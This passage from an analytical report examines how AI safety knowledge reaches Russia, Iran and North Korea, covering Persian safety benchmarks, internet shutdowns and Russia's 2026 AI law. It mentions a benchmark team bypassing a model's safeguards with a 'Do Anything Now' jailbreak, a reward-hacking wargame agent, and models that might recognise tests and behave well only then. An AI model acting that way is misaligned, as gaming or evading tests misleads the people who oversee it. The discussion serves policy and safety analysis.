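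Some of these neurons might respond to the Persian language rather than to anything cultural. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on Wikipedia articles and removed any neuron that also specialised in the matching language. On average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons remained. The researchers could change how a model handled one culture, separately from its language and from other cultures, by setting chosen neurons to zero.

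The method extends other researchers' technique for finding language neurons, published about 18 months earlier. Namazifard has continued to work with colleagues in Denmark. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati, 2026) measures what the internal layers of a Persian model represent about grammar. Basirat works in Copenhagen, and Baradaran Hemmati works at a translation agency in Mashhad.

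These studies support the parity view for interpretability, at least in universities. However, they deal with counting, culture and grammar and, like the Moscow studies, do not cover the subjects that most worry safety researchers, such as deception.

### A safety benchmark in Persian

Sber and T-Tech published no tests of how their models respond to harmful requests. *ELAB* (Pourbahman, Rajabi et al., 2025) reports such tests in Persian on seven models, including Dorna2, a Persian adaptation of Meta's Llama 3.1. The team came from Sharif and MCILAB, whose name suggests a link to MCI, Iran's largest mobile operator.

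The team started with four foreign test sets, including HarmBench and a collection of attacks people had written against Anthropic's models. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to translate the questions into Persian, then translated them back to check the meaning and had native speakers review them.

The team used models from the Canadian company Cohere to generate new questions. SafeBench-fa, for example, began with 300 questions on subjects such as violence, privacy and harm to children, and a reviewer removed unsuitable ones, leaving 206. To produce a harsher set, the team bypassed a Cohere model's safeguards with a well-known type of prompt called "Do Anything Now". It also collected 6,651 offensive comments and swear words from Persian websites for a set called GuardBench-fa.

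GPT-4o mini marked each model's answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the average marks, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | HarmBench in Persian, safety questions | SafeBench-fa | GuardBench-fa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 98.4 | 95.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | 95.7 | 95.1 | 40.7 |
| Aya Expanse 8B (Cohere) | 84.4 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| Dorna2 8B (adapted from Llama 3.1) | 74.1 | 63.5 | 79.1 |
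| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 67.9 | 70.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Alibaba) | 61.5 | 59.5 | 46.5 |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 52.9 | 65.1 | 43.4 |

Dorna2 responds well to insults but ranks sixth of seven on SafeBench-fa. These results can't show whether adapting Llama to Persian weakened its safety training, because the team didn't test the original model. T-Tech didn't compare its adapted version of Qwen with the original either, so neither Iran nor Russia has yet produced the comparison most needed to test the inheritance view.

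The overall ranking could hide Dorna2's weakness in handling harmful requests. Pourbahman and colleagues describe a model's final score as its average over all the questions, and 52 per cent of the 12,779 questions come from GuardBench-fa. With every question weighted equally, Dorna2 scores about 78 and comes third. Gemma 2 2B, which handles harmful requests much better, scores about 63.

The marking instructions also mix safety with language by telling GPT-4o mini to give zero to any answer that isn't in Persian. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb therefore gets no marks if it refuses in English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), one of the two models tested answered in English 35 per cent of the time when testers wrote to it in Persian. A model that answered in English that often would score 65 out of 100 under ELAB's marking,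 even if it refused every harmful request.

An average mark is also a poor guide to the worst answers. A model averaging 6 out of 10 may give mediocre answers throughout, or it may refuse properly six times in ten and give dangerous help the other four. And because GPT-4o mini translated, sorted and marked the questions, any misunderstanding of Persian on its part could affect every stage.

ELAB still shows that safety methods were adopted. HarmBench reached the Sharif team within 14 months of its publication, whereas T-Tech's paper reported no use of it after 22 months. This is probably because academics can publish a new benchmark as a result in itself, while a company has to decide to look for faults in its own product. The flaws in ELAB's scoring rules also fit the view that safety knowledge arrives late, since a team can run a test long before it learns to distrust the scores, but many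 Western benchmarks have had similar flaws.

### Testing foreign models

Another Sharif group tested the models that frontier developers offer online. *EPT Benchmark* (Mirbagheri, Mirkamali and colleagues, 2025) uses about 200 Persian prompts on each of six subjects. ChatGPT compared each model's answer with an expected answer, and human experts then reviewed the answers and voted.

| Model | Acceptable answers to safety prompts |
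|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 62.2% |
| Grok 3 | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 56.7% |
| Mistral 3 | 56.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 48.8% |

With 200 prompts, the margin of error is about four points for Claude and seven for GPT-4o. Claude's lead is real, but the differences among the models that scored in the fifties could be due to chance. The safety prompts cover attempts to bypass safeguards, toxic language and misuse. Because the benchmark judges answers partly by Persian-Islamic values, a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model gave dangerous help.

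Qwen's low score counts against the inheritance view, since Qwen is also the Chinese model family that Russian businesses use most. Older Qwen models also did much worse than Google's in ELAB. In Ivanova's tests, one complied with nearly all harmful requests in Tajik, a form of Persian written in Cyrillic. Training data probably contains far more Persian in its usual script, which may make models' refusals more reliable in that script.

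Researchers outside Iran also study AI safety in Persian. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* found that safeguards were weaker in Persian than in English, although the Persian answers mostly followed safety guidelines. When testers asked for malware, for instance, one Persian answer gave only general information about software development. Iranian developers can use such findings without running the tests themselves.

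The two Sharif groups, like the researchers in Moscow, evidently had access to strong American models despite the companies' restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve Iran, and neither group's description of its methods explains how it got access.

### Persian models and the national platform

ELAB covered only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so that each would fit on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Persian models of this size can start from foreign weights, as Dorna2 did. *MELAC* (2025) compared 41 models on Persian language and Iranian culture. OpenAI's models performed best, and models adapted for Persian still had weaknesses.

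Iranian officials unveiled a prototype national AI platform in March 2025. They described it as open-source and able to keep running if the country lost its international connections. They don't appear to have published safety tests of it or a full account of the models behind it.

MCILAB's *Open Persian LLM Alignment Leaderboard*, hosted on Hugging Face, publicly compares the safety of some Persian models using ELAB. One entry is called sialk_dpo, so its makers probably used direct preference optimisation, as Sber and T-Tech did. Its scores on individual tests range from about 27 to 83. A public ranking gives Iranian developers a reason to improve their models' safety scores, but there is no documented case of one delaying or changing a model because of the results. Russian developers lack this incentive if buyers look only at mathematics and conversation.

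Safety is still a small part of Persian-language evaluation. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) reviews eight Persian benchmarks and describes only ELAB as covering alignment and safety. The others test knowledge, medicine, politeness and reasoning about language, among other things.

### The internet shutdowns

The Iranian government cut international internet access for several days in June 2025, during a war with Israel, and cut it again on 8 January 2026, amid protests. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) argues that the regime had come to treat isolation as a long-term strategy. The longest shutdown began after the American and Israeli strikes of 28 February and lasted until 26 May, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance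 in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) describes the restoration as gradual, so some people must have regained access later.

During these months, American law's exemption for published papers and GitHub's licence to serve Iran made little difference. Springer Nature Research Communities' *Standing with Researchers in Iran* describes researchers who could not submit manuscripts, upload revisions or answer reviewers. Learners lost access to online courses, and safety testers lost access to the hosted models they used to score their results.

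Downloaded models kept working, however. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that the authorities kept the domestic network running while dismantling international connections. An Iranian company with Qwen on its own servers could therefore keep using it and even offer it to customers.

A shutdown can therefore delay safeguards without delaying dangerous abilities. In the earlier example, a developer ran a downloaded model without the right safeguard for 3 + 6 − 4 = 5 months. If the developer downloads the model just before an 88-day shutdown, and the shutdown delays the safeguard by the full 88 days, the safeguard takes about nine months to arrive instead of six. The developer then runs the model without it for about eight months. If the shutdown begins before the download, it delays both the model and the safeguard, and the time without the safeguard may not change.

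Some people stayed online, and Filterwatch found signs that the authorities were exempting selected users and services. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) tracked exempted accounts that kept posting on X, where they helped the state influence how the war was portrayed. Digital Impact Lab also reported complaints by Iranians on social media in September that some institutions keep their connections during cuts.

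If the state grants exemptions to organisations it finds useful, a military laboratory is more likely to get one than a student teaching themselves interpretability. This is an inference, because nobody has published a list of exempt laboratories. Excluding such students would seriously harm safety research, since self-teaching is one of the easiest ways into interpretability.

RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* describes a draft law that would further increase censorship and limit access. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedoms, cut Iran's internet score from 13 to 9 out of 100 in 2026, according to Radio Farda. China has the same score, yet its developers make some of the world's best open-weight models. A country can censor heavily and still produce strong AI research if its specialists can reach foreign work, so Iran's total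 shutdowns matter more than its score.

### Visas and emigration from Iran

In June 2025 the United States barred most Iranians, including new students, from entering the country. American universities enrolled more than 10,000 Iranians in the 2023–24 academic year, many of them postgraduates. The ban closes the most direct route into the American groups that do much of the world's safety research, though Iranians can still apply to universities in Europe and Canada.

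The shutdowns made applying harder. A photograph in the Reuters Institute's *How to cover a country cut out from the Internet* shows a woman in Tehran on 25 January trying to get online to check a visa's status.

Emigrants from Iran have contributed a good deal to research on robustness, which concerns whether a model still works when someone tampers with its input. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli studied at Amirkabir University in Tehran before moving to Switzerland, where he led the development of DeepFool, a widely used method for finding the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier fail. Some researchers return to Iran. Mohammad Hossein Rohban did postdoctoral research in Boston and now runs a laboratory at Sharif that works on robust and interpretable machine learning. Researchers who return bring tacit knowledge to Tehran, but the American ban makes returns rarer by stopping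 people from going to the United States.

Researchers in Iran remain in contact with the diaspora. In 2026, researchers in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States reviewed papers on Persian and related languages alongside colleagues at the University of Tehran and the Part AI Research Center, the Iranian developer of Dorna. Nobody seems to have counted the safety specialists who have left Iran, so it is not known whether a larger share of safety researchers than capability researchers has left.

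### What North Koreans publish

38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found 161 papers with North Korean authors that potentially involved AI, published between 2017 and 2023. That ranked North Korea 145th of 160 countries. Sber and AIRI together published well over twice as many papers in 2025 alone.

The count is rough. 38 North searched an international database for about 800 technical terms, some of which cover ordinary statistics, so not every paper counted is about AI. The database also leaves out North Korean journals, where much of the work probably appears.

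Chinese institutions took part in roughly 70 of the papers, more than 40 per cent. The most active partners included Northeastern University and Harbin Institute of Technology, both in north-eastern China. A UN resolution of November 2016 bans most scientific cooperation with North Korea, but some of the joint papers may come from projects that began earlier.

One such paper, from 2017, used a neural network to control electric motors for industrial robots. A North Korean author, Ryongho Jon, had earned a doctorate at Northeastern University in the school where a Chinese co-author taught. Researchers acquire tacit knowledge best by spending years in a foreign laboratory, and 38 North worries that North Korea could apply what its researchers learn there to weapons. These researchers could learn safety skills the same way, but only from hosts who practise them. 38 North's list of subjects includes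 robotics, textiles, speech synthesis, remote sensing and cryptocurrency, but not alignment or interpretability.

Kim, who surveyed domestic journals as well, also describes no work on either subject, but he does mention a study that aimed to make nuclear reactors safer by using an algorithm to arrange their fuel rods. A search for North Korean papers on "AI" and "safety" could easily return this study, though it concerns reactor safety rather than AI safety.

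A wargame that Kim found in a 2022 issue of the journal *Information Science* is more relevant. It trains a simulated fighter by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for winning the battle, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survives. Depending on how these rewards are weighted, the fighter might learn to fire one accurate shell and then hide. It would score perfectly on accuracy and survival without trying to win. The customer-service assistant that closes complaints by promising refunds has the same kind of problem.

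Anyone who trains a system with rewards has to notice and correct bad ones to get a useful result, so developers learn some alignment skills through ordinary capability work, even in North Korea. But these skills only cover failures the designer can see, and a deceptive model's failures would be harder to see.

### What passes through a closed network

Most North Koreans who use a computer can reach only a domestic network. A small number of officials and specialists can use the global internet, usually under supervision, and others depend on what these people bring in.

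File size is hardly an obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes in a common format, as much as 10,000 research papers of 1.6 megabytes each. Someone who can bring in one model could bring in a large collection of safety papers on the same drive.

The constraint is more likely to be what people ask for. An engineer who wants a better chatbot will ask for Qwen or a training recipe by name. A safety test gets in only if someone has heard of it and thinks it is worth asking a colleague with access to get it. This is inference, but it fits 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), which describes a habit of reusing public code with few changes instead of developing something new. Reuse can also bring in safety methods by accident, because a copied model or code library may come with refusals, filters or tests.

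Kim points to other routes into North Korea, including cloud services, emailed model files and international conferences. One North Korean firm advertises joint research with technology companies from more than 20 countries, though the advertisement is weak evidence that these partnerships exist.

### Workers under false identities

North Korea also places computer specialists in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Most are there to earn money. According to 38 North, some have permission to steal intellectual property, and some look for work in AI development.

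In one case, a worker got an interview at an AI-focused organisation through a recruiter in Florida. The worker pasted subtitles of the interviewer's questions into a language model and used its answers. About 20 other companies offering AI jobs showed interest in the worker on the same day. The account comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, so outsiders can't check it. 38 North doesn't report that the worker got the job.

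38 North says such jobs provide training as well as access to secret technology. Some reports suggest that North Korea's military intelligence agency is setting up an AI unit, Research Center 227, near universities that train its specialists. Skills learned abroad could spread from there.

Covert acquisition probably yields more capability methods than safety know-how. North Korean workers apply for jobs in AI development, where they are most likely to see training code and data. The people directing them want money, weapons and better hacking tools, and a test for deception in AI models provides none of these. This is an inference from the workers' jobs and their superiors' motives, since no public inventory shows what the workers have taken from AI companies.

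A thief who copies all of a company's private code may get its safety tests and filters along with its training recipes. A remote job also gives an infiltrator colleagues who review their code and explain what is wrong with it, which published papers can't do. An infiltrator could in principle learn more about safety testing this way than an honest researcher in Moscow who can't get a visa. However, someone who holds several jobs at once and lets a language model answer the questions is unlikely to learn much.

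North Koreans also have practice defeating safeguards. 38 North describes operators who manipulated photo submissions to get past identity checks, and hackers who used WormGPT, a tool for writing malicious code. Safety testers also need to know how safeguards fail, so some of this skill could transfer, but only if someone in Pyongyang wants to test North Korea's own models.

### Missing records

Nearly all the evidence that North Korea lacks AI safety research is the absence of any record of it. Fountain of Wisdom, the chatbot it has shown in public, has no published safety tests, but its makers haven't published a technical account of its training either. The lack of published tests is therefore weak evidence that nobody ran any.

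The 161 papers are also too few to settle the matter. If 1 per cent of North Korean AI papers dealt with safety, a random sample of 161 would still have about a 20 per cent chance (0.99¹⁶¹) of including none. The real sample is less informative than a random one because it ends in 2023, soon after chatbots became popular, and 38 North didn't search specifically for safety research.

Showing that safety work is absent would require evidence such as a complete index of recent domestic journals, or testimony from a former developer that nobody tested the models. Neither seems to be public. North Korea's small AI sector and its government's priorities make serious alignment work unlikely, but this judgement is based on incentives, not on evidence from its laboratories.

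### The three countries compared

| | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Mostly available; some throttling | Available except during shutdowns | Available to a small, supervised group |
| Released artefacts | Companies and institutes adapt or study foreign models | Universities test foreign models; Dorna2 adapts one | Probably uses foreign open weights |
| People | Heavy losses at some leading institutions; some contact continues | Large diaspora; American entry ban | Students abroad, Chinese co-authors, covert workers |
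| Strong hosted models | Researchers use them despite blocks | Researchers use them despite blocks, except when offline | Overseas workers use language models |
| Best documented safety work | Interpretability and a guardrail | Persian safety tests and interpretability | None known |
| Quality of the evidence | Good for research, poor for products | Fair for universities, poor for companies and the state | Very poor |

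Much as in Russia, researchers in Iran adopt safety methods they can publish on, while developers report little about the safety of their products. Iran's universities have done more public testing for harmful answers than Russia's two best-documented model builders, but Iranian researchers can lose internet access at any time.

GPT-4o mini graded answers for both T-Tech's steering experiments and Sharif's safety benchmark. If OpenAI more strictly enforced its restrictions on access from Russia, Iran and North Korea, academics who openly use its models in published work would probably lose access before North Korean operatives, whose job includes hiding their identities and locations.

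## What these governments mean by safe AI

Engineers in Moscow and Tehran can learn how to train a model to refuse requests, but someone still has to decide which requests it should refuse. Governments influence that decision through what they demand of developers and what they reward. Russia has set out its demands in more detail than Iran or North Korea. Its first federal AI law took effect on 1 September 2026, and developers who want its benefits will have to show that their models respect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

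### Russia's law on large models

Russia's lower house of parliament passed Law No. 243-FZ in two days in July 2026, according to CNews's *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект* (2026), and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July. The law covers "large foundation models". According to the definition quoted in linux.org.ru's *Госдума России приняла закон* (2026), such a model has at least a billion parameters, handles many different tasks, can serve as a basis for other software, and works at or above the level of human intellectual activity in pursuit of goals that a person has set. Lawmakers therefore allowed for models that outperform people, but assumed that these models pursue the goals people give them, which alignment researchers consider the hard part.

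The law creates two privileged classes of model. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a guide by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, describes them in detail.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Russian state, or Russians with no other citizenship, control the developer | Same |
| Control of the model | The Russian developer controls it at every stage | The Russian developer sets its essential features, such as structure and adjustable parameters |
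| Origin | The developer can reproduce the whole process, including training | Foreign components allowed under an open licence |
| Data | Stored and processed in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Same |
| Content | Complies with Russian law and traditional values | Same |

GigaChat, which Sber trained from scratch, is an obvious candidate for sovereign status. T-Tech built T-pro from Alibaba's Qwen3, so it could qualify as a national model at most. A bank that runs Qwen unmodified probably could not register it at all. The reproducibility rule may help safety a little, since a developer who can repeat a training run is more likely to find the cause of a fault.

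Only developers of registered models get the law's copyright exemption for training data and, according to linux.org.ru, access to data from federal information systems. *Промпт перемен* (Белый, 2026) reports that the government also plans easier paperwork and favourable terms for renting data centres. Applying is voluntary, but a model that passes the values check becomes eligible for state support and government contracts, as BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reported.

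The government can also reserve whole sectors for registered models. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko named education and public administration among the likely sectors (Белкин, 2026). Models already in use in those sectors on 1 March 2027 can stay until September 2032 if their data remains in Russia (sl.legal, *Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026). A school or hospital that installs a Chinese model this winter could therefore run it for more than five years without it being checked under these rules.

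### The values check

In November 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published draft rules for the check. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей* (2026) reports that the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would run the check at the state's expense from March 2027. Developers would have to disclose a model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to its programming interface. The institute would then ask the model test questions and compare its answers with reference answers, partly using other neural networks as judges.

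Outside safety testers often struggle to get unlimited access to a company's model, but Russian law gives developers a strong incentive to grant it to the institute. The institute could use the same access, with different questions, to measure how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. Some of its existing questions may be useful for this, because Russian law bans spreading instructions for making explosives and drugs, and a check on legal compliance could cover them.

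The design also has weaknesses. The institute would update and publish the questions no more than once a year. Publishing them lets outsiders see what the state counts as a wrong answer, but it lets developers train on them, so a pass may show only that a developer has prepared well. The programming interface doesn't give access to a model's internal activity, so the institute couldn't use interpretability to find out why a model gave an acceptable answer.

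The institute is independent of Sber and Yandex but not of the state. In August companies were still discussing a plan to send their data to an independent testing laboratory, according to Говорит Москва's *«Ведомости»: в России нейросети проверят на духовность и нравственность* (2026). RIA Novosti's *"Яндекс" рассказал о подготовке концепции проверки ИИ на духовные ценности* (2026) reported that Yandex took part in a meeting at the ministry about how to run the check. Developers elsewhere also help to write standards, and often know best what is practical.

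### Safety duties in the law

Apart from the values check, developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set rules for operating the model, and keep technical documents that let someone assess whether it is safe to use. None of the duties that Pepeliaev Group lists concerns a model escaping human control, deceiving its testers or helping to build a weapon. The firm's guide doesn't mention outside safety tests either. The Russian word *безопасность* means both safety and security, so a company could meet a duty of *безопасность* by protecting its servers from hackers.

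An earlier version of the bill came closer to a safety law. It required developers to get a model certified as "trusted" before government bodies or critical infrastructure could use it. It also made developers and operators liable if they knew, or should have known, that their system could cause harm, unless they could prove they had done everything possible to prevent it, according to mv.legal's *Russia unveils new AI bill*. Parliament passed neither provision. Denuo, another law firm, links the changes to a presidential council on civil law, which objected that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. These objections don't suggest that anyone set out to weaken safety, but the liability rule would have given companies a financial reason to look for dangerous behaviour in their systems, and nothing in the final law replaces it.

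Later rules could fill the gap. The law is a framework, and according to sl.legal, the authorities haven't yet set penalties for breaking it. Its stated aims include the security of "the person, society and the state", which is broad enough to justify a test for dangerous capabilities if the ministry wanted one. CNews's *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) describes the rules that the ministry put out for comment in November. They concentrate on which models count as sovereign or national.

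### Trusted AI

The Institute for System Programming is a reasonable choice of tester because it is known for tools that find faults in software and has run a research centre for trusted AI since 2021. At the centre, "trusted" mostly means that a system is hard to attack and free of hidden flaws. Its researchers have worked on hardened versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow, the foreign code libraries that developers use to build neural networks, and have studied how small changes to an image can fool programs that rate image quality.

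In 2024 the institute joined Russia's Academy of Cryptography and a national centre for digital cryptography in founding a consortium to study AI security. The founders' expertise is in defending models against outsiders, and the consortium focuses first on attackers who tamper with a model or steal its data. This work overlaps with AI safety, because a hidden instruction in training data can make a model misbehave whether it got there deliberately or by accident. But the consortium doesn't seem to have published tests of whether a Russian model deceives its own developers.

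### The same tools for weapons and politics

The techniques that stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can also stop it from criticising the president. Sber and T-Tech both use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, whatever the subject. For a question about who started the war in Ukraine, the preferred answer could be a refusal or the official account.

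Operators can just as easily choose which subjects a filter blocks. A typical guardrail scores a request for each category of harm and blocks it if any score is too high. Suppose a request for a joke about a minister scores 0.01 for weapons and 0.9 for politics, and the limit is 0.5. The request passes if the operator screens only for weapons, but is blocked if the operator also screens for politics. Deputy minister Alexander Shoitov said in April 2026 that AI should have censorship at both the input and the output, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). Frontier developers filter for weapons at the same two points. Steering can also suppress either weapons or politics.

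Under the definition of alignment used so far, a censored model follows its developer's intentions but frustrates its user's. Training a model to give the official account instead of refusing to answer also creates a safety problem. If most of the training data contradicts that account, the developer is rewarding the model for saying things that the rest of its training would lead it to treat as false. Researchers who study deception are trying to prevent this habit, though nobody has shown that it spreads from politics to other subjects.

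Evidence from 2025 suggests that Russian models mostly refuse to answer rather than give biased or incomplete replies. The Atlantic Council cites a study that measured high levels of this "hard censorship" in GigaChat and YandexGPT, but it doesn't give the rates. A high rate would also be ambiguous, because a cautious company may have its model avoid all politics. If a model refused 40 of 100 questions about Russian politicians and 38 of 100 about foreign ones, it would be avoiding politics in general. If it refused 40 and 5, that would suggest it was protecting the Russian government.

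Officials can attack a company even when its chatbot refuses to answer a political question. In May 2024 the former president Dmitry Medvedev criticised Yandex's assistant Alice for declining to answer a question about monuments to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader who collaborated with Nazi Germany. *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025) reports that Medvedev called Alice's creator "a terrible coward" and hinted that Yandex's managers should be labelled foreign agents. Journalists at Meduza later found that Alice also refused to discuss Putin.

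The values check will probably increase such caution. The Atlantic Council expects developers to go beyond the rules to be sure of passing, and simple arithmetic supports this. Refusing a question is worthwhile for a company whenever

*p* × *F* > *U*,

where *p* is the chance that an official objects to the answer, *F* is the cost of losing registration and *U* is the value of a satisfied user. If losing registration costs 100,000 times as much as one disappointed user, the company should refuse any question with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that loss. Medvedev's complaint changes the sum by adding a cost to refusing, which pushes companies towards giving the official answer.

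The check may also affect the safety training that Russian models inherit. A developer who wants national status for a model based on Qwen has a reason to retrain it on approved answers, and earlier experiments found that retraining for an unrelated purpose can weaken refusals. The institute may notice this if its questions include requests for help with explosives, but a model could pass with its other refusals badly weakened if the questions cover only history, patriotism and family life.

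### Whether censorship teaches safety skills

One hopeful view is that censoring a model teaches engineers skills they could also use to make it safer. To censor a model well, they have to write clear policies, label data, train classifiers, anticipate how users will try to get round the restrictions, and check that they aren't blocking harmless questions. Safety teams do the same work to prevent misuse. An engineer who has spent two years stopping users from tricking Alice into discussing Putin would need little retraining to stop them from getting bomb-making instructions.

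China is the best evidence for this view. According to Dobrynin, its developers have censored language models since 2023, both by selecting training data and by training models to refuse requests. Chinese teams also made the guardrails that beat Russia's HiveTraceGuard-Pro in a comparison of 35. But China has far more AI engineers than Russia, so censorship may not be the reason. And Alibaba's Qwen did poorly on safety tests in Persian and complied with nearly all harmful requests in Tajik. Chinese companies have the skills but have not applied them equally to every kind of harm or every language.

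The pessimistic view is that Russia will use its few specialists to work on political content. Dobrynin argues that tight censorship would strain Russia's limited resources, including its processing power, but the argument about processing power seems weak. T-Tech's whole round of preference training took about 900 chip-hours. A source close to Sber told Dobrynin that the bank had acquired around 9,000 graphics chips since February 2022. If those were as fast as T-Tech's, they could do the same work in six minutes. A guardrail of 0.6 billion parameters that reads everything a 32-billion-parameter model reads and writes adds only about 2 per cent to the computation. Selecting trillions of tokens of training data would take more computation, but developers already filter that data for quality.

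The argument about staff is stronger, because political demands change with the news and the work never ends. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* claims that political pressure forces Russian companies to keep readjusting their models. The centre campaigns against Russia, so its claim needs some caution, but the Alice affair shows how such pressure arises. Neither Sber nor Yandex publishes how many people work on political content or on safety, so outsiders can't tell how much censorship has displaced safety work. It may not displace any at a company that has no plans to study deception.

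The two kinds of work also differ in how a team learns of its failures. When a chatbot says something disloyal, a user posts a screenshot and an official complains, so the company finds out quickly and for free. A model that hides its aims gives users nothing to report. Suppose examiners ask 300 questions. If a model gives a forbidden answer to one question in 100, they have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one. If it does something dangerous in one case in 100,000, the chance is 0.3 per cent, and it would be lower still if the model recognised the test and behaved well during it. To find rare failures, examiners would need other methods, such as targeted attacks or inspecting the model's internal activity, and a values check gives them little reason to develop any.

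Censorship is therefore likely to improve Russia's protection against people who misuse chatbots, but to do very little for research on AI deception and loss of control. The added protection would be a real benefit, because T-pro's developers reported no tests of how the model responds to harmful requests. But when a company passes a state examination, both the company and its customers may believe that it has dealt with safety.

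### What officials and company heads call a risk

Putin's main concern is that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of users and so shapes their minds, a danger he described at Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026. Теляшев (2026), in *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети*, reports that Putin wants Russia to set its own standards for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) reports that he called this a matter of the sovereignty of "our thinking" and urged officials to digitise more Russian material for training.

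Some of this overlaps with ordinary safety concerns. A developer who adapts a foreign model inherits tendencies that are hard to see. Developers could start looking for them with the University of Tehran's method for finding neurons that respond to one culture, which already covers Russian. Putin, however, worries about whose values a model serves, and assumes that a Russian developer can give it the right ones. Dobrynin reported that the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin put the aim more bluntly in December 2024, when he called for a Russian AI that will answer "without thinking" that Crimea, Kyiv and Odesa belong to Russia.

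Russian officials have occasionally recognised other dangers. In a 2017 speech, Putin said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict and that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The clearest reference to loss of control is in a voluntary code of ethics from 2021, whose signatories include Sber and Yandex. Its clause on self-improving systems recommends that developers cooperate to identify ways of creating "strong" AI and to prevent the threats it may carry, and says that the state should control its use. The code has no penalties, and the 2026 law doesn't make this clause binding. When the UN Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, Russia's representative questioned whether the Council was the right place for that discussion.

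Company heads such as Herman Gref of Sber talk more about falling behind. According to the Atlantic Council, Gref's deputy Alexander Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that Sber was offering AI to countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America that can't afford to build their own. Vedyakhin conceded that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they could be adapted to local conditions and the needs of the state. A foreign government could ask for its own list of forbidden subjects, so Sber can sell its skill at controlling content. No customer is known to have asked for a test of whether GigaChat deceives its operators.

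Iran doesn't appear to have a registration check like Russia's. Its Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution approved a national AI strategy in 2024. Its 2009 computer crimes law already punishes people for spreading falsehoods online, so anyone who runs a public chatbot has a reason to censor it. Researchers at Sharif University have taken a step towards a values check by scoring models partly on Persian-Islamic values. In August 2024 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, warned that foreign powers might create an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Iran would then need permission to use parts of the technology. The atomic agency's inspectors had spent two decades examining Iran's nuclear programme, so an Iranian official may see an offer of help with AI safety as the start of another inspection.

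## Whether to pass on safety knowledge deliberately

Iranian officials might distrust an American offer of help with AI safety, and many American officials would not want to make one. Most safety methods are already public, and nobody can withdraw them. Governments and companies can still withhold unpublished material, such as frontier developers' private tests, and help from people who know how to use it.

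### Reasons to help a rival

An AI system that spreads through computer networks or helps someone make a pathogen can hurt people in any country, so no government gains when a rival loses control of one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint safety research might succeed even if attempts to restrict AI fail. Such research would make it more likely that whoever first deploys a superintelligent system knows how to align it. The paper also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

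The least careful developer deserves attention because it can account for most of the total risk. Suppose four developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a careless fifth has a 20 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.8, or 26 per cent. Halving the careless developer's risk reduces this to 17 per cent, while eliminating the risk from all four of the others reduces it only to 20 per cent. The argument fails if the frontier developers are the dangerous ones, which they may well be.

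The giver loses almost nothing when someone copies a method. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop's proceedings, adds that safety and performance are separate streams of research, so countries can cooperate on one while restricting the other. It says this separation is why commercial laboratories are often willing to release their safety tests.

### Reasons to refuse

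RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, argues that safety and performance often overlap. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also help someone train a model to carry them out. In a few cases, discoveries in interpretability have inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips. The commentary is about China, but Russian developers are short of chips too.

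The earlier formula for exposure, *d* + *s* − *c* months, shows when this overlap matters. If sharing brings the safeguard forward by *a* months and the dangerous ability forward by *b* months, exposure becomes

*d* + (*s* − *a*) − (*c* − *b*) = *d* + *s* − *c* − (*a* − *b*).

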